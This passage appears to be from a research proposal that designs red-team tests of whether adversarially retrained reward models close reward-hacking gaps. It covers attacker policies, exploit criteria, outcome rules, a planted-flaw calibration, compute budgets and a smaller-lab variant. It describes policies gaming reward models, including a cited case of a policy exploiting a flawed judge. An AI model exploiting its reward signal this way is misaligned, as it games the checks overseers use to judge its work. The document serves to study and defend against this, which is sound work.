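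A judge model from a third family supplies gold scores throughout training. At each budget, people compare 50 randomly chosen answers from every attacker with ordinary answers to the same prompts, without knowing which is which. This requires 4,500 comparisons. An answer counts as an exploit if people consider it worse than the ordinary answer and its standardised margin is at least 2 under the reward model being attacked. An attacker succeeds if at least five of its 50 answers are exploits.

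The developer records the following rules before training any attacker. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the numbers refer to the 15 attackers trained against the adversarially retrained models.

| Outcome | Result that counts as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Closed | None succeeds at the large budget, at least 12 of 15 succeed against the controls, and gold scores at equal KL distance are no lower than with the controls |
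| Costlier | At most three succeed at the small budget but at least eight at the large one, mostly with known families |
| Existing gap | At least eight succeed at the small budget, and most of their exploits also have margins of 2 or more under the original model |
| New gap | At least eight succeed at the small budget, and most of their exploits have margins below 1 under the original model and every control |
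| Hidden | People find that at least eight succeed, but the judge model finds at most three |

Any other pattern is inconclusive or a mixture. A hidden gap can also be either existing or new, so the developer should score its exploits with the old models too. Some prompts should have checkable answers, in case people and the judge model overlook the same mistakes.

If all 15 attackers fail, that supports closure, but the 95% upper limit on the share of similar attackers that would succeed is still 18%. For any one kind of attacker, the limit is 45%, because it is based on only five failures.

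The developer also needs to know that the attackers can find an existing flaw. Lyu and colleagues checked this by building a judge that accepted every answer written outside the required box, and their policy began to exploit it at step 150. A developer could similarly add a bonus for an unusual phrase to a copy of the original reward model. If an attacker misses that flaw at the large budget, its failure against the retrained models is little evidence that those models have no flaws.

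The cost estimate uses the GPU-hours that Bukharin and colleagues report for A100 GPUs, tripled for attackers at the large budget.

| Part | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers that find exploits for two rounds of retraining | 2 | 192 | 384 |
| Reward model between the rounds | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Reward models to test | 11 | 32 | 352 |
| Attackers at the large budget | 45 | 576 | 25,920 |
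| Attackers against the planted flaw | 3 | 576 | 1,728 |
| Total | | | 28,416 |

This is about 42 times the compute for the whole Adv-RM procedure, and it excludes the judge model and human labor. The ordinary policies that start from the developer's own model have to finish because they supply the gold scores at each KL distance, but the other two kinds of attacker can stop once they succeed. If they all succeed at the small budget against the original and control models, 20 runs end early and the total falls by a little over a quarter, to 20,736 GPU-hours.

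### Two tests for a smaller team

A team that can run only two of these tests should train fresh policies against control and adversarially retrained reward models, then score every exploit the policies find with all the reward models, including the original. Fresh policies can find exploits nobody anticipated, and comparison with the controls shows how much of any improvement comes from the adversarial examples. Scoring the exploits takes almost no compute and helps distinguish gaps that already existed from those retraining created.

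A small laboratory could run this experiment with 3-billion-parameter models. Tamber and colleagues needed about 36 GPU-hours to train a reward model with their most demanding method and about 80 to train a policy, on different types of GPU. Training three reward models of each kind, and one policy for each reward model, would take about 700 GPU-hours. People would compare 50 answers from each policy, 300 in total, with ordinary answers, because a judge model might overrate the same answers that the reward models do.

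The team can leave out the training attack, which would probably fail under most of the outcomes anyway. Leaving out held-out attacks loses more information, although a fixed set of them can't reveal a gap that nobody thought to include. Leaving out the runs with a large training budget loses the most. Without those runs, if the policies trained on the adversarially retrained models find no gaps, the team can't tell whether the gaps are closed or just take more training to find, so it should use the reward model only for training runs of about the length it tested.
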